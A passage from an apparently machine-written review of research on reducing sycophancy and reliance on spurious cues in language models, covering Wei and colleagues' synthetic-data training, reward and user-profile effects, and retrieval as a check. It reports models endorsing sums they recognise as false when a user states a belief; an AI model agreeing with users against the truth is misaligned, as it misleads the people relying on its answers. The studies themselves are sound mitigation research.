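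A recent experiment on SNLI seems to avoid the loss of accuracy. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The method weights each training item by 1/*c*^1.5, where *c* is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its top label, rather than multiplying probabilities as the title suggests. This reduces the weight of items that the hypothesis-only model confidently mislabels, which could teach the main model not to rely on the cue.

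The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The higher figure can't be right for this comparison, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be correct, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the items. The lower figure is far below the 67.0% that a bag-of-words classifier reached in the audit by Gururangan and colleagues, so the hypothesis-only model had apparently missed much of the cue. Lower agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that the main model had stopped using the rest of the cue.

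### Making the user's opinion uninformative

These experiments are good evidence that surface cues cause wrong labels, since weakening a named cue reduces the errors it predicts. But they don't involve assertions about the world. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) come closer in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, where they tried to remove the user's opinion as a cue.

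Researchers tested four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, with between 8 and 540 billion parameters, on 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When asked only whether they agreed with a sum, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every one. When the prompt also said that the user was a professor of mathematics who believed the sum, all four models tended to agree with it, so the three larger models were endorsing sums they could recognise as false.

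To train the models not to rely on a stated opinion, Wei and colleagues built claims from 17 existing language datasets. If a dataset labelled "this movie is great" as positive, for example, they could produce the true claim that the sentence is positive or the false claim that it isn't. To each claim they added the opinion of an invented professor, who agreed or disagreed at random, so the opinion gave no information about whether the claim was true.

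They also removed every claim that a model judged wrongly when it saw no opinion. To a model that can't tell whether a claim is true, the training data appear to reward agreeing with the professor at random. One of the 62-billion-parameter models scored close to 100% on the sums after training with this filter, but behaved erratically after training without it.

After 1,000 training steps, the three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, whatever the professor believed, even though the training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it could never tell true claims from false ones and the filter had kept examples it got right by chance. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answer, the four models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

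The result from Wei and colleagues is the most direct evidence that removing reliance on a cue can reduce untruthful outputs. The larger models already had the right information, but the user's opinion led them to endorse falsehoods. Training that made the opinion uninformative largely stopped this. However, every sum in the test was false, so a model that always disagreed would also have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues didn't test true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them. The training data did include true claims, for which the right answer was to agree, and this gives some reassurance that the models didn't just learn to disagree.

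The sums were also wrong by a factor of at least 100,000, and real users make subtler mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that newer models lost accuracy in every configuration when exercises included wrong suggestions from the user. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best without suggestions, but became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a plausible justification taken from another model's mistake. Some of that loss may come from the persuasive argument rather than the user's opinion.

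*SWAY* (2026) isolates the effect of the user's stance by changing only that stance and keeping the factual content the same. One version of a prompt presupposes that a claim is true and the other that it is false, so a model that answers them differently must be responding to the stance. Applying this test to true and false sums would show whether the models of Wei and colleagues had learned to ignore the professor's opinion or just to disagree with it.

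Their training changed scores on two standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning by only −1.6% to +0.6%. But questions on such benchmarks don't come with a user's opinion, and any harm would appear in conversations where the user is right and the model is wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models often move towards a claim in the prompt even when nobody presents it as the user's belief. Sycophancy may therefore come partly from learning too readily from the prompt, an ability that is otherwise useful. For example, if a user mentions that a certain Petrov was born in Toronto, the model should normally take this into account.

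### Changing the reward and the context

Another approach is to change what training rewards. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. They selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they compared a scoring guide that emphasised it with one that suppressed it.

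They measured inappropriate agreement, which is when the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. After 1,000 steps, it was 2.95 percentage points more common with the emphasised guides. Values chosen at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that the reward can cause some sycophancy, but the effect was small even with values picked to produce it, and only one small model was tested.

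Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Across 14 models, inserting a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Inserting conversations with a different user also raised it, while long analytical text on unrelated topics lowered it slightly. The user's message was the same each time, so the added context must have caused the difference. Leaving out the profile would avoid this increase, but would also lose the benefits the profile was meant to provide.

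Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose rebalancing the comparisons that reward models learn from. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim in Chatbot Arena, public voters preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. Giving more weight to comparisons where raters preferred a correction might therefore help, but the researchers didn't test this.

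Many of the test messages concern moral views or users' opinions of themselves, so a model can agree inappropriately without saying anything false about the world. The measure of inappropriate agreement also combines agreement and validity in one number. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately.

Only two of these eight training experiments report both how far the model relied on the cue and how often its answers were true: the one by Wei and colleagues, and Wang's (2024) *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*. Wang also used synthetic data and reports higher accuracy and less sycophancy, but this is weak evidence because the test had only 100 true-or-false questions. In both studies, the cue is the user's opinion, not a name or a co-occurrence. The five benchmark studies measure reliance on a cue,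 and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure inappropriate agreement, but none of these six measures how often the model's answers are true.

### Breaking the correlation or adding a check

Many remedies for false statements leave the correlation in place. Wang and colleagues point out that the typical response to errors in training data is to clean the data. Cleaning doesn't remove a surname correlation, which can exist even when every sentence in the data is true.

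Retrieval, or searching for documents before answering, can prevent false statements without changing what the model has learned. Suppose a model uses the surname to answer 1,000 questions about where people called Petrov were born, and 100 of its answers are false. If a search finds 800 of the birthplaces and the model uses them, about 20 false answers remain. This is a large improvement for users, but it doesn't show that the surname caused the errors, because search would also have removed 80% of them if the model had been guessing at random.

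Retrieval also works only if the model uses the retrieved text. The experiments with renamed people and places showed that a model can keep giving an answer it associates with a question even when the passage gives a different one. The remedy for knowledge overshadowing, which amplifies a neglected word in the prompt, addresses this failure directly, but it also leaves the learned association intact.

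Refusal fine-tuning, which teaches a model to decline, is another check. It became less effective as the planted surname correlation grew stronger, so weakening the correlation should make it more effective. The evidence about the cause comes from varying the correlation rather than from adding refusals.

Adding true biographies of Petrovs born outside Russia would break the correlation between surname and birthplace itself. To use this as a causal test, researchers would have to keep the number of texts about each tested person the same, because otherwise the model might improve just by learning more about them. They would then count false answers and refusals separately, both for people whose birthplaces the model has learned and for strangers. The models of Wang and colleagues made almost no false statements about known people, so any large drop in false answers would probably have to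 come from questions about strangers, and would require the model to decline to answer instead of guessing at random.
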